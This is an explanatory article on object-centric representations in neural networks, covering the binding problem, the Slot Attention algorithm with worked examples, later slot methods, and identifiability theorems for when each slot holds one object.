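# Object-centric representations and what they reveal about neural networks

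## What are object-centric representations, and why might they be easier to understand?

An object-centric representation stores a scene inside a neural network so that the information about each object has its own vector (an ordered list of numbers) or group of vectors, separate from the information about other objects and the background. Most of this work is in computer vision, where the scene is a photograph or a computer-generated image and the objects are cups, cars, people or coloured blocks. Many researchers hope these representations will help networks learn from fewer examples and cope better with new combinations of familiar things, and some want to model how people perceive. Ease of understanding is another common motive. Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, name interpretability alongside generalisation and reasoning.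 However, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, reviewed the field's stated motives and found only limited empirical support for the usual claims, including a better understanding of representations.

### Encoders, probes and interventions

A network that handles images usually begins with an encoder, which turns the image into vectors for the rest of the network to use. A common design is the vision transformer, which divides the image into a grid of small squares called patches and computes one vector for each. With patches 14 pixels wide, an image 224 pixels on a side becomes 256 vectors, each about a thousand numbers long in the larger models. These vectors are called patch features or dense features. Many encoders also compute a single vector that summarizes the whole image.

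This design doesn't reserve a vector for the dog or the ball. A large dog covers dozens of patches, and at every layer each patch's vector takes in information from the others, so the vector for a patch on the dog's ear may also carry information about the ball and the lawn. A representation is entangled when the same numbers mix information about several objects or properties. Reading such a representation one number at a time seldom explains much. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, describes how a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts with no evident connection.

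Researchers therefore need indirect ways to find out what the vectors hold. One is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes an encoder's vectors as input, while keeping the encoder frozen. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. To test whether the vectors carry colour, researchers collect vectors from many labelled images and train the probe to predict "red" or "blue". If the probe does well on new images, the vectors contain colour information that it can use.

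The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) says it is less obvious what else follows from that success. A large probe may compute the answer itself from loosely related cues. As one safeguard, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and counting as evidence only how much better it does on the real ones. Even a simple, well-controlled probe may read information that later layers never use.

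Researchers can address that gap with an intervention, in which they change part of the network's internal state while it runs and see how the output changes. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, did this with a vision-language model, a language model that also receives image features and answers questions about them. The image showed four coloured shapes in a two-by-two grid, and the model had to complete a sentence giving the colour of one shape. Earlier analysis had suggested that the model retrieves the colour using an internal code for the object's position, so the researchers swapped the position codes of two objects without changing the image. When they did this in the layers that retrieve the colour, the model's answer switched to the other object's colour, with a measured efficacy of 93 to 99% depending on the pair of positions. The same swap had far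 less effect in earlier layers.

### The binding problem

Suppose an encoder detects four features (red, blue, square and circle) and represents a picture by recording which are present. A red square beside a blue circle and a blue square beside a red circle both give "red, blue, square, circle". The encoder detects every feature correctly but loses the difference between the scenes. No later layer, however large, can recover it, because the layer receives the same input both times.

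Binding means grouping the features that belong to one object and keeping them separate from the features of other objects. The difficulty of doing this is called the binding problem. Machine learning took the term from neuroscience. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates the problem with a red apple and a green pear, and traces a simple version of it in neural networks back to 1961.

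In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) turn the example into a measurable quantity. They describe a scene with two lists of ones and zeros. The feature code F marks which features are present anywhere in the scene, and the object code O marks which combinations of features exist as objects.

| Scene | Feature code (red, blue, square, circle) | Object code (red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle) |
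|---|---|---|
| Red square and blue circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Blue square and red circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

The binding information in a representation Z is then I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z), where H(O) is the uncertainty, in bits, about which objects are present, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. If the two scenes in the table are equally likely, H(O) is one bit. A representation that binds colour to shape supplies that whole bit, while the bare record of features supplies none of it. In richer scenes the features do narrow down the objects, so the researchers also compute I(O; Z | F), which counts only the information Z adds once the features F are known.

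They applied the measure to DINOv2-Large, a widely used vision transformer trained without labels, on pictures that each held 18 objects drawn from 64 combinations of colour and shape. Their best probe recovered 48.5% of the binding information from the summary vector and 92.2% from the patch features. The two sources were almost equal for which colours and shapes were present, so the summary vector specifically lacked information about which colour went with which shape. Position probably accounts for much of the difference. The objects never overlap, so each has its own patches, and a patch that falls on a red square can carry both its colour and its shape.

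One could try to avoid the problem by giving every combination of properties its own unit, such as one for red squares and another for red circles. But the number of units multiplies with every new property. Greff and colleagues point out a subtler drawback, which is that features specific to each object have no common format. The units for red squares and red circles share nothing that marks both objects as red, so the objects are hard to compare.

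Greff and colleagues divide binding into three parts. Segregation is forming objects out of raw input, such as by grouping the pixels that make up a square. Representation, in their narrower sense, is keeping the square's features separate from a circle's while encoding both in the same format, so that "red" looks the same wherever it occurs. Composition is using the separated objects, for example to work out whether the square is to the left of the circle or what will happen if it moves. Greff and colleagues were aiming for human-level generalisation, and ease of understanding was at most a by-product. *Lost in the Slots* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division to organise its tests of recent object-centric models. The division is useful because a network can succeed at one part and fail at another, as when an encoder outlines an object well but loses its colour.

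There is no single right way to segregate a scene into objects. For Greff and colleagues, what counts as an object depends on the context and the task. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues give the example of a chair, which can count as one object, as a back, a seat and legs, or as many small surfaces. Any score for how well a network separates objects therefore measures how closely the network matches someone's way of dividing the scene.

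Separating objects is also different from separating the properties of one object, which is called disentanglement. The record "red, blue, square, circle" is disentangled because it has one number for each property, but it does not separate the objects. Conversely, a vector that represents only the square may mix colour, size and position across all its numbers. A researcher could tell which object the vector represented but would still need a probe to learn that the object was red.

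### Where the objects come from

A sentence such as "the network has learned objects" can describe three quite different situations, depending on how the objects got into the system.

Designers sometimes build object-centric representations into a network's architecture, usually with slots, a fixed set of vectors that are each meant to hold one object. The best-known method is Slot Attention, a 2020 algorithm in which slots compete for image features. Finding separate slots in the trained network is not a discovery, because the designers put them there. But training determines what each slot holds, so researchers can test whether the contents match the objects that people recognise. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues observe that a slot can help to reconstruct the image features without corresponding to any meaningful object or part.

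Other systems use a separate model to find the objects. Rubinstein and colleagues used a separately trained segmentation model to outline every object, then masked out the rest of the picture and passed each object separately through an ordinary encoder. On computer-generated scenes of 11 to 23 objects, the outlines from one such segmentation model scored 63.8 out of 100 for overlap with the true outlines, compared with 29.9 for the best slot method tested. Such a system can show how much a classifier gains from having its objects separated, but not whether the encoder would have kept them apart by itself, because the encoder never received two objects together.

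The remaining possibility is that object representations emerge in a network that nobody designed to have them. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for them in standard pretrained encoders with a same-object probe, which predicts from the features of two patches whether they belong to one object. Only this case really tests whether a network has learned objects, because neither the architecture nor a detector supplied them. However, the probe is trained on human annotations of what counts as an object, and its success shows that the information can be read out, not that the network computes in terms of objects.

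### Inspecting, explaining and verifying

"Easier to understand" can mean at least three things. It may be easier to inspect what a network stores, to explain why it produced an output, or to verify a claim about it. Evidence for one of these need not carry over to the others.

Object-centric representations may be easier to inspect because they address the binding problem. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that ordinary probing yields concepts, such as "cat", when we would often like propositions, such as "the cat sat on the mat". With an entangled representation, probes for red and for square can both succeed without showing whether the square is red. If each object has its own vector, an investigator can apply both probes to the same vector and learn whether that object is a red square. The mask, the region of the image assigned to that vector,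 shows which object it is. This works only if the vector holds the object's properties in readable form, which giving each object its own vector does not guarantee.

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) argues that objects are the natural units of visual reasoning, so explanations that refer to them are more detailed and closer to how people think. Its system extends the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then decides from those concepts alone. A detector crops the objects, a second module scores each crop and the whole image for a list of concepts, and a linear layer makes the decision from the scores. One test category is "Pair of Pets". A list of concepts for the whole image might include "dog" but would have no obvious way to record that there are two.

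However, the way such a system combines the scores matters. The researchers tried several methods. Placing the scores end to end preserves which object had which concept, but taking the highest score for each concept across all objects does not. If the concepts are single properties, the second method reduces a red square and a blue circle to "red, blue, square, circle", which brings back the binding problem one step before the decision.

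An explanation of a model's prediction can be convincing but wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) therefore separates plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. In its example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes assessing faithfulness as an open problem, since researchers have only proxies that rest on different assumptions. Both papers are about language models, but the distinction also applies to images, and explanations built from objects seem especially likely to be convincing even when they are unfaithful. People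 already see the world as objects, so an explanation that outlines a cow and labels it "cow" will look right even if the classifier responded to the grass. The grass would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about.

Verification is the most demanding task. A developer might want to establish that a classifier ignores the background, even in images unlike any in the test set. Barez and colleagues argue that such claims need evidence from inside the network, because behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Object structure would seem to help, because if all the information about the background is in its own vectors, the developer can delete those vectors and see whether the answers change. This is much harder in an entangled representation, where attempts to erase one kind of information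 may leave traces of it or damage something else.

This argument holds only if the vectors really separate the cow from the background. If the cow's vector also contains information about the background, deleting the background's own vectors will leave the answers unchanged, and the classifier will pass the check while still relying on the grass.

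## How does a network put objects into separate slots?

Most slot-based systems use Slot Attention or a variant of it. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues designed this module in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020) to condense an encoder's feature vectors, one for each position in the image, into a handful of slots. They tested it mainly on object discovery, which means finding object masks without labels. A decoder rebuilt the image from the slots, and the error in the rebuilt image was the only training signal. Later researchers have changed the encoder, the decoder and what the decoder must rebuild, but most have kept the Slot Attention algorithm.

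### The algorithm, step by step

Suppose the encoder supplies N feature vectors, x₁ to x_N, and the designer chooses to use K slots, s₁ to s_K. The algorithm draws each slot's starting value at random from a single normal distribution, whose mean and spread the network learns during training. The draw has to be random because every slot goes through the same calculations, so two slots that started identical would stay identical. Sharing one distribution also lets a user draw more slots at test time than the network had in training.

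Each round begins by scoring every feature against every slot:

Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D

Here k and q are learned linear maps that turn features and slots into vectors with D entries each. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so the score is high when they point the same way. Dividing by √D keeps scores from growing with D.

A softmax then turns the scores into shares. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive numbers that add up to one:

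Aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ)

The sum in the denominator runs over the slots, so the shares of any one feature add up to one across all the slots. Next, the algorithm divides each share by the slot's total over all the features and takes a weighted mean:

Wᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ / Σₘ Aₘⱼ  and  uⱼ = Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ v(xᵢ)

The index m runs over the features, and v is another learned linear map. Without this division, a slot covering a hundred patches would receive a far larger update than a slot covering five. Locatello and colleagues found that training was more stable with the mean than with a plain sum.

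Finally, a gated recurrent unit, a small learned network, combines the old slot sⱼ with the update uⱼ to produce the new slot. An optional second network refines the result. All slots share these networks. The whole round then repeats, three times in the original training setup.

In a one-dimensional example, the three features are 2, 1.8 and −2, and there are two slots, A starting at 1 and B at −1. Here k, q and v leave their inputs unchanged, and each slot's weighted mean directly replaces its old value.

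| Feature | Score with A | Score with B | Share to A | Share to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | −1.8 | 0.973 | 0.027 |
| −2 | −2 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.982 |

Slot A moves to (0.982 × 2 + 0.973 × 1.8 − 0.018 × 2) / (0.982 + 0.973 + 0.018), which is about 1.86. The same calculation with the last column moves slot B to about −1.83. Another round moves them to about 1.90 and −1.99, almost exactly the averages of the two groups.

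### Why the slots compete

In ordinary attention, the softmax runs over the inputs, so each slot's weights over the features sum to one regardless of what the other slots do. This makes little difference in the example above, because the slots start on opposite sides. If A instead starts at 1 and B at 0.5, a softmax over the inputs moves both slots towards the positive features. They reach about 1.87 and 1.65 after one round and are both near 1.9 after the next, so neither represents the feature at −2.

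With the softmax over slots, the same starting values put A at about 1.29 and B at −0.31 after one round, and at 1.82 and −1.66 after two. The feature at −2 matches both slots poorly, scoring −2 with A and −1 with B. But its shares must add up to one, so B, the better match, receives 73% of it, which is enough to move B below zero. Researchers call this competition, because a larger share for one slot means a smaller share for the others, and no feature can be left out. When Locatello and colleagues applied the softmax over the inputs instead, performance fell significantly in object discovery and in a task where the network had to list each object's properties.

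*More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026), a paper on robots that learn by imitation, reports how seven slots divided a real encoder's output for a scene of 196 patches. One slot took 122 patches of table, while smaller ones covered the cube and the goal marker. The paper argues that since no slot can take in the whole image, the model can no longer use statistics of the whole scene as a shortcut. That seems too strong, because a patch vector from a vision transformer already carries information from elsewhere in the image, so a slot can hold information about things outside its mask.

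### Rebuilding the image, and where masks come from

The rounds of attention produce a grouping, but nothing so far makes it a grouping by object. In object discovery that pressure comes from the decoder, which has to work from each slot separately. It copies the slot's vector to every position of a grid, adds a code for the position, and runs the same small network over the grid. The output for each pixel is a colour and a fourth number, called alpha, for how strongly the slot lays claim to that pixel. A softmax across the slots turns the alphas into weights mₖ, and the rebuilt image is the weighted sum of the separate pictures ŷₖ:

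y = Σₖ mₖ ŷₖ

The weights mₖ serve as the masks. Each slot is a short vector that the decoder turns into an image without access to the other slots, so it helps if each slot describes something coherent, such as one blue cylinder.

This worked almost perfectly on CLEVR6, a set of computer-generated images with up to six simple solids. Locatello and colleagues scored the masks with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measures agreement between two groupings and is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they agree only by chance. Slot Attention scored 98.8 (ARI × 100), compared with 60.4 for a plain network in its place. It scored 98.5 on a greyscale version, so colour was not essential. However, the score excluded background pixels, which the network typically spread evenly over all the slots. This foreground-only score, usually written FG-ARI, is still standard.

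The attention shares A can also serve as masks. They show where a slot drew its input from, whereas the decoder's weights show where the slot contributes to the output. The two may differ, so anyone reading a picture of slot masks as an explanation should check which kind it shows. Locatello and colleagues used no decoder for the property-listing task, and the attention masks scored 78.0 on scenes with up to ten objects.

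### From pixels to pretrained features

The original system did not work well on photographs. *Object-Centric Pretraining via Target Encoder Bootstrapping* (2025) describes the usual outcome as slot collapse, in which slots cover blocks of neighbouring positions instead of objects. This probably happens because the network is trained to reproduce pixels. It can reduce its pixel error quickly by getting the colours roughly right, but colour is a bad guide to objects in photographs. For example, a person may wear a white shirt and dark trousers against a white wall.

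*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) introduced DINOSAUR, which keeps Slot Attention but trains the decoder to reconstruct pretrained features instead of pixels. A frozen vision transformer, pretrained without labels using a method called DINO, computes a feature vector hᵢ for each image patch. The training loss is ‖y − h‖², the squared difference between the decoder's output y and these features. Pretrained features tend to be similar across a whole object, even where its colours differ, so they are easier to reconstruct from a slot that covers one object. DINOSAUR was the first fully unsupervised object-centric method to find objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

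The researchers tested which part of the change mattered and found that it was the reconstruction target. Slot Attention produced striped masks when it received pretrained features but the model still reconstructed pixels. Training an encoder from scratch with pretrained features as the target worked about as well as using a pretrained encoder. The target features did not have to come from DINO, since features from four different self-supervised methods gave FG-ARI scores between 37.7 and 40.9 on COCO.

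On computer-generated scenes with realistic textures, pixel-trained Slot Attention did worse than k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, applied directly to the DINO features. Some of the object structure was therefore already in the pretrained features, so slots trained on them are not evidence that the slot mechanism found all of that structure itself.

The choice of decoder also affects what ends up in a slot, and a decoder that reconstructs better does not necessarily separate objects better. DINOSAUR has two decoders. One decodes each slot separately, much as in the original system, and the other is a transformer that predicts the patch features one after another using all the slots. On COCO the transformer roughly halved the reconstruction error, from 0.31 to 0.16, but it also tended to put several objects of the same kind into one slot, which the simpler decoder did less often.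 The researchers suggest that this happens because the transformer has access to the whole image.

### Slots as components of a mixture model

Slot Attention closely resembles expectation maximisation, the algorithm statisticians have long used to fit mixture models. In a mixture model, each data point comes from one of K components, and the analyst has to work out where the components lie and which component each point came from. The algorithm alternates between computing the probability that each point came from each component and moving each component's centre to the average of the points, weighted by those probabilities.

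*Meta-probabilistic Modeling* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) matches the two algorithms term by term. The attention shares correspond to the probabilities, and the weighted mean corresponds to the update of the centres. In the worked example, the match is exact in the first round. A mixture of two equally common normal distributions with variance one, centred at 1 and −1, gives the same shares as in the table. Later rounds match only approximately, because Slot Attention scores by dot product and the standard mixture scores by distance. *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention* (2024) therefore instead compares Slot Attention to a mixture of von Mises–Fisher distributions, which suit a dot product because they describe directions rather than positions.

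Unlike a full Gaussian mixture, Slot Attention tracks only the centre of each cluster and has no explicit number for how common each cluster is. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Mixture Module* (2023) uses a full Gaussian mixture, which also accounts for how far features lie from their cluster's centre and how large each cluster's share is. Some of the proofs about when slots must recover the true objects also rely on treating slots as a mixture.

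Zhang and Wang go further and attribute Slot Attention's success mainly to this hidden clustering model rather than to its attention mechanism. An experiment by Locatello and colleagues only partly supports this claim. When they removed the learned maps, the normalisation and the recurrent unit, leaving a soft version of k-means with dot-product scores, the score on CLEVR6 fell from 98.8 to 75.5. Clustering alone therefore achieves most of the score on these simple scenes, but the learned parts still add substantially to it.

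### Splitting, merging and the number of slots

Slot Attention requires choosing the number of slots in advance, just as a mixture model requires choosing the number of components. Locatello and colleagues used seven slots for scenes of up to six objects and advised using a rough upper bound on the number of objects. Spare slots did little harm on their images, because the network learned to leave them empty apart from some background.

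In more realistic scenes, the spare slots usually do not stay empty. Moon, Seong and Heo (2026), in *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum*, explain that using more slots generally improves reconstruction, and that the loss does not reward giving an object only one. Several slots can therefore split a car between them if this lowers the error. *HCLSM* (2026), which describes a model that predicts how a scene will change, reports an extreme case in which all 32 slots stayed active in a scene of three objects, about ten per object.

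Splitting one object across several slots is a failure for anyone who wants to inspect the network, because no single slot holds the whole object and deleting one slot does not remove the object. The opposite failure is merging, where one slot covers several objects. Merging recreates the binding problem within the slot, because the properties of all those objects share one vector.

Merging is most common in crowded scenes. *Unsupervised Structural Scene Decomposition via Foreground-Aware Slot Attention with Pseudo-Mask Guidance* (2025) attributes this to several causes: slots do not explicitly encode boundaries or which object is in front, neighbouring objects may look alike, and the features may already mix their information. Very small objects tend to disappear into the background.

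Moon and colleagues measured both failures on YouTube-VIS, a set of real videos. They counted a slot as belonging to an object if at least half of the slot's area lay inside it. A leading earlier method averaged 1.38 slots per detected object. Their own method, which starts training with two slots and later adds copies of the slots with the largest reconstruction error, averaged 1.26. The number of objects per slot, measured with a slightly different matching rule, also fell from 1.21 to 1.18, so the reduction in splitting did not come from more merging. These averages make both methods look better than they are because they leave out objects that no slot matched. With the new method, only 30.3% of the objects had a slot whose mask overlapped them by at least half (the shared area divided by the combined area), compared with 24.9% for the earlier one.

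Other researchers let the number of slots vary from image to image. *Adaptive Slot Attention* (2024) adds a module that selects which slots to keep, and suppresses the rest during decoding. *MetaSlot* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a codebook of 512 prototypes, each a typical slot vector learned from the whole dataset. It runs Slot Attention once, matches each slot to its nearest prototype, and deletes all but one of the slots that share a prototype. It then runs Slot Attention again, starting from the remaining prototypes. On COCO this raised FG-ARI from 38.6 to 40.3, and ARI over the whole image from 17.2 to 22.4.

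However, the deletion rule, which is meant to stop one object from being split across slots, could cause separate objects to be merged. Liu and colleagues show that slots started from one particular prototype consistently represent umbrellas, which they present as a sign that the slots are interpretable. But if a photograph contains two umbrellas and both match that prototype, the system will treat one as a duplicate.

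*When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that combines slots instead of deleting them. It computes how much the attention maps of each pair of slots overlap, merges the pair with the greatest overlap, and repeats until no pair's overlap exceeds a threshold. Adding it to DINOSAUR raised the overlap with labelled objects from 44.0 to 47.8 on PASCAL VOC, another set of photographs. The method suits slots that share patches. But if one slot takes the front of a car and another the back, with a clean border between them, their maps hardly overlap and the car stays split.

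It is hard to say how much progress this is, partly because researchers disagree about the FG-ARI score. Moon and colleagues treat a higher score as direct evidence of less splitting. Chatzisavvas and colleagues refuse to report it because it favours merging, even though their method would have raised it from 32.2 to 64.1 on one dataset. Having to preset the number of slots also remains a problem. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (November 2026) lists it as a limitation and deals with it by discarding slots that have almost no attention after the final round, using a rule-of-thumb cut-off.

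### What the design settles in advance

Even the adaptive methods start from a maximum number of slots, and this choice strongly affects the results. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained DINOSAUR with 7 slots and with 35. On COCO, FG-ARI fell from 39.9 with 7 slots to 20.3 with 35. The mean best overlap, which averages how well the best-fitting slot matches each labelled object, also fell, from 28.0 to 22.9. But on PACO, a dataset with labels for objects and their parts, the mean best overlap for objects rose from 18.2 to 23.1. When a language model used the slots to answer questions about images, it also did slightly better with 35 than with 7. The best number of slots therefore depended on the labels or task used to evaluate them.

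The softmax over slots also limits the network to a single partition of each image. Each patch's attention weights sum to one across the slots, so a patch on a car's wheel cannot belong fully to both a wheel slot and a car slot. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues tried to solve this by stacking two layers of Slot Attention, one for objects and one for parts. The layers produced groupings at two levels, but the part slots matched only about 2% of the labelled parts in PACO, counting an overlap of at least half as a match.

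The algorithm also has no built-in notion of an object. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that it does not distinguish between grouping by object, by colour or by position, and that the training task alone drives it towards objects. The grouping also depends on the model's random starting values. When they trained five models on CLEVR6 with eleven slots, differing only in those values, one model put the background in its own slot, while the typical solution was to spread it over all the slots. On a simpler dataset, one run in five cut the images into stripes.

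A tidy partition is therefore partly a result of the architecture. Slot Attention divides every image into at most K regions, whether or not it has learned anything about objects, so its clean coloured masks can look convincing even when it hasn't. One safeguard is to compare the masks with a partition that involves no learning. The DINOSAUR paper did this by cutting each image into regular blocks. On its computer-generated scenes, Slot Attention trained to reconstruct pixels scored about the same as the blocks.

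## When can it be proved that each slot holds one object?

Several groups have looked for conditions under which a network trained without labels must give each object its own slot. Their results are identifiability theorems, which show that any network meeting certain conditions recovers the true variables behind the data, apart from harmless differences such as the order of the slots. If a real network met those conditions, someone inspecting it could rely on the separation of its slots without testing every case.

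### Why good reconstruction is not enough

Suppose each image shows two balls, at heights a and b. An encoder could store a in one slot and b in the other, or it could store s = a + b in one and d = a − b in the other. In the second case neither slot describes a single ball, but a decoder can still rebuild every image perfectly, because it can recover both heights from a = (s + d)/2 and b = (s − d)/2.

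*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) describes the general problem. Let z be the true variables and f the generator, the process that turns them into an image x = f(z). For any invertible function v, the variables v⁻¹(z) produce exactly the same images when fed into a generator that first applies v and then f, so no amount of data can distinguish the two descriptions. A 1999 proof shows that the problem remains even when the true variables are statistically independent. Theorists therefore have to restrict either the generator or the distribution of the variables, and most proofs about slots restrict the generator.

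### A theorem about pixels and objects

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues proved what they believe was the first such theorem in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (2023). They describe a scene by K true slots, z₁ to z_K. Each slot is a list of M numbers giving one object's properties, such as its position, size and colour. The generator f must be invertible, so two different scenes never produce the same image, and both f and its inverse must be smooth.

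Each pixel must also depend on at most one object, a condition the researchers call compositionality. Let Iₖ(z) be the set of pixels that change when slot k changes slightly:

Iₖ(z) = {n : ∂fₙ/∂zₖ ≠ 0}

Compositionality means that Iₖ(z) and Iⱼ(z) never overlap when k and j are different slots. The sets can vary from scene to scene, because objects move.

The remaining condition, irreducibility, prevents a true slot from holding two things at once, such as a cup in its first few numbers and a plate in the rest. It uses the Jacobian J, a table of sensitivities with a row for each pixel and a column for each number in the slots. The rank of a set of rows is the number of independent ways in which those pixels can vary. If S₁ and S₂ are two groups that together make up an object's pixels, the groups are independent when

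rank J(S₁ ∪ S₂) = rank J(S₁) + rank J(S₂)

Irreducibility rules this out for every way of dividing any object. For example, if a single number controls the brightness of two pixels, each pixel has rank 1 and the pair also has rank 1, so the pixels belong to the same object. If a different number controls each pixel, the pair has rank 2 and the pixels count as separate objects. Most everyday objects probably pass this test because their parts move together, as the front and back of a car do.

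The theorem allows objects to be correlated, because the independence it assumes concerns how the scene produces the image, not how often objects occur together. A method that looked for statistically independent parts of an image might wrongly merge a coffee cup with a table, since the presence of a cup makes a table more likely.

Now suppose that a trained encoder is smooth and invertible, that it has K slots of M numbers each, and that its decoder lets at most one slot affect each pixel. The theorem then says that every true slot zₖ has exactly one learned slot ẑⱼ such that

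ẑⱼ = hₖ(zₖ)

where hₖ is an invertible function. The learned slot contains all the information about object k and none about any other object.

### Why a slot cannot mix two objects

The proof compares ranks. An invertible function links the true variables to the learned ones, so any set of pixels has the same rank under the true generator as under the learned decoder. The pixels of a whole object have rank M. The pixels that one learned slot controls have rank at most M, because the slot contains only M numbers.

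Suppose M is 4 and one learned slot affects pixels of both a cup and a plate. If the slot covers the entire cup, the cup's pixels already have rank 4. The plate varies separately, so including even one of its pixels raises the rank to at least 5, but the slot's four numbers can produce a rank of at most 4.

If the slot covers only part of the cup, other slots must cover the rest. Suppose each of the two parts has rank 3 because it responds to the cup's horizontal position, vertical position and colour. In the learned decoder the parts depend on different slots, so their ranks add up and the whole cup has rank 6. But the cup has only four properties, so its rank must be 4. Irreducibility guarantees that however any object is divided, the ranks of its parts add up to more than M, the rank of the whole object, so no object can be spread over several slots.

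A slot might still control only the cup's pixels while storing the plate's colour in a number that the decoder ignores. The theorem excludes this too, because describing the cup takes all M of the slot's numbers, leaving none for the plate's colour. This step requires the learned slots to be exactly as large as the true ones, but in practice they are usually larger.

### Measuring how much slots share pixels

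To check the pixel condition in a trained network, Brady and colleagues introduced the compositional contrast:

C(f, z) = Σₙ Σₖ<ⱼ ‖∂fₙ/∂zₖ‖ · ‖∂fₙ/∂zⱼ‖

For each pixel n, it multiplies the sensitivities to every pair of slots and adds up the products. The result is zero only if no pixel responds to more than one slot. An image of two pixels and two slots gives a small example:

| Pixel | Sensitivity to slot 1 | Sensitivity to slot 2 | Product |
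|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The contrast is 0.30, all of it from the second pixel. A second theorem shows that if the reconstruction error and the contrast are exactly zero across the data, the learned slots match the true ones as before.

The raw contrast can be misleading because it depends on the overall size of the sensitivities. Halving every sensitivity in the table cuts the contrast to 0.075, although the second pixel still depends on both slots as evenly as before. The researchers therefore scaled each pixel's sensitivities by their average when they compared models trained on images.

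They first tested the theory on artificial data built to meet its assumptions, training 180 small networks with two, three or five slots. They scored each network by how well each learned slot predicted its matching true slot, minus how well it predicted the next-best one. Networks with low reconstruction error and low contrast scored high, and those with high contrast scored worse.

The researchers then trained Slot Attention, an earlier slot model called MONet, and a simpler autoencoder on images of two to four coloured shapes. They did not train these models to reduce the contrast, since that takes a great deal of computation for large networks. The contrast fell during training anyway, and models with lower contrast and lower reconstruction error generally scored higher. This supports the theory, but the evidence is only a correlation on one simple dataset.

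In the same experiment, slots in all three kinds of model also held some information about a second object. This leakage fell less reliably than the other errors as reconstruction and contrast improved. Each slot had 16 numbers, while each object had only five properties. The researchers suggest that the models stored this information in the spare capacity and that the decoder then ignored it. Such leakage would undermine any check that works by deleting the background's own slots.

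### Unfamiliar combinations of objects

The 2023 theorem assumes that training covers every combination of object properties, which no real dataset does. Training images may include many cows and many beaches but never a cow on a beach. Whether each slot still holds one object in such an image depends partly on the decoder.

Lachapelle and colleagues studied additive decoders, which turn each slot into its own picture and add the pictures together:

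f(z) = Σₖ fₖ(zₖ)

An additive decoder allows two objects to affect the same pixel, as long as their contributions add together. The researchers proved that perfect reconstruction with this decoder separates the objects if the true generator is also additive and "sufficiently nonlinear", and some milder conditions hold.

The two balls show why linearity is a problem. If a pixel's value equals a, it can be written in terms of the mixed variables as s/2 + d/2. This is a sum of one part per slot, so an additive decoder can produce it from the wrong variables. If the value equals a², it becomes (s² + 2sd + d²)/4, and no additive decoder can produce the term 2sd. The requirement of sufficient nonlinearity ensures that such terms do not all cancel.

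Lachapelle and colleagues tested this on images of two balls that moved up and down, leaving out of the training set every image with both balls in the upper half. They scored each model by the correlation between the learned and true heights, out of 100. The model with an additive decoder scored 91.5 and the one with an ordinary decoder scored 70.6, although both reconstructed the images well. On the unseen images with both balls high, they scored 89.5 and 73.7. The additive decoder had learned to draw each ball at every height, so it could draw the new combinations by adding the pictures of the two balls.

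However, someone inspecting a network on a new image gets the slots from the encoder, and a decoder that generalises does not guarantee an encoder that does. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, address this with an extra training step. They take the slots from two training images, shuffle them into a new combination z′, decode it into an image, and encode that image again. The loss penalises any difference between the original slots and the recovered ones:

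L = E‖ĝ(f̂(z′)) − z′‖²

Here ĝ is the encoder, f̂ is the decoder, and E is the average over shuffled combinations. The researchers proved that if this loss and the reconstruction error are both zero, an additive decoder that meets the pixel condition gives correct slots for every combination of familiar objects. The true generator must again meet the conditions of the 2023 theorem. The training data can leave out many combinations but must include each object in all its possible states.

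They tested each ingredient on Slot Attention, using images of two shapes that did not overlap. The table gives R², which is 1 when the slots predict the objects' true properties perfectly.

| Version of Slot Attention | Familiar combinations | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Additive decoder | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Additive decoder and extra loss | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| The same, with fixed starting slots | 0.99 | 0.94 |

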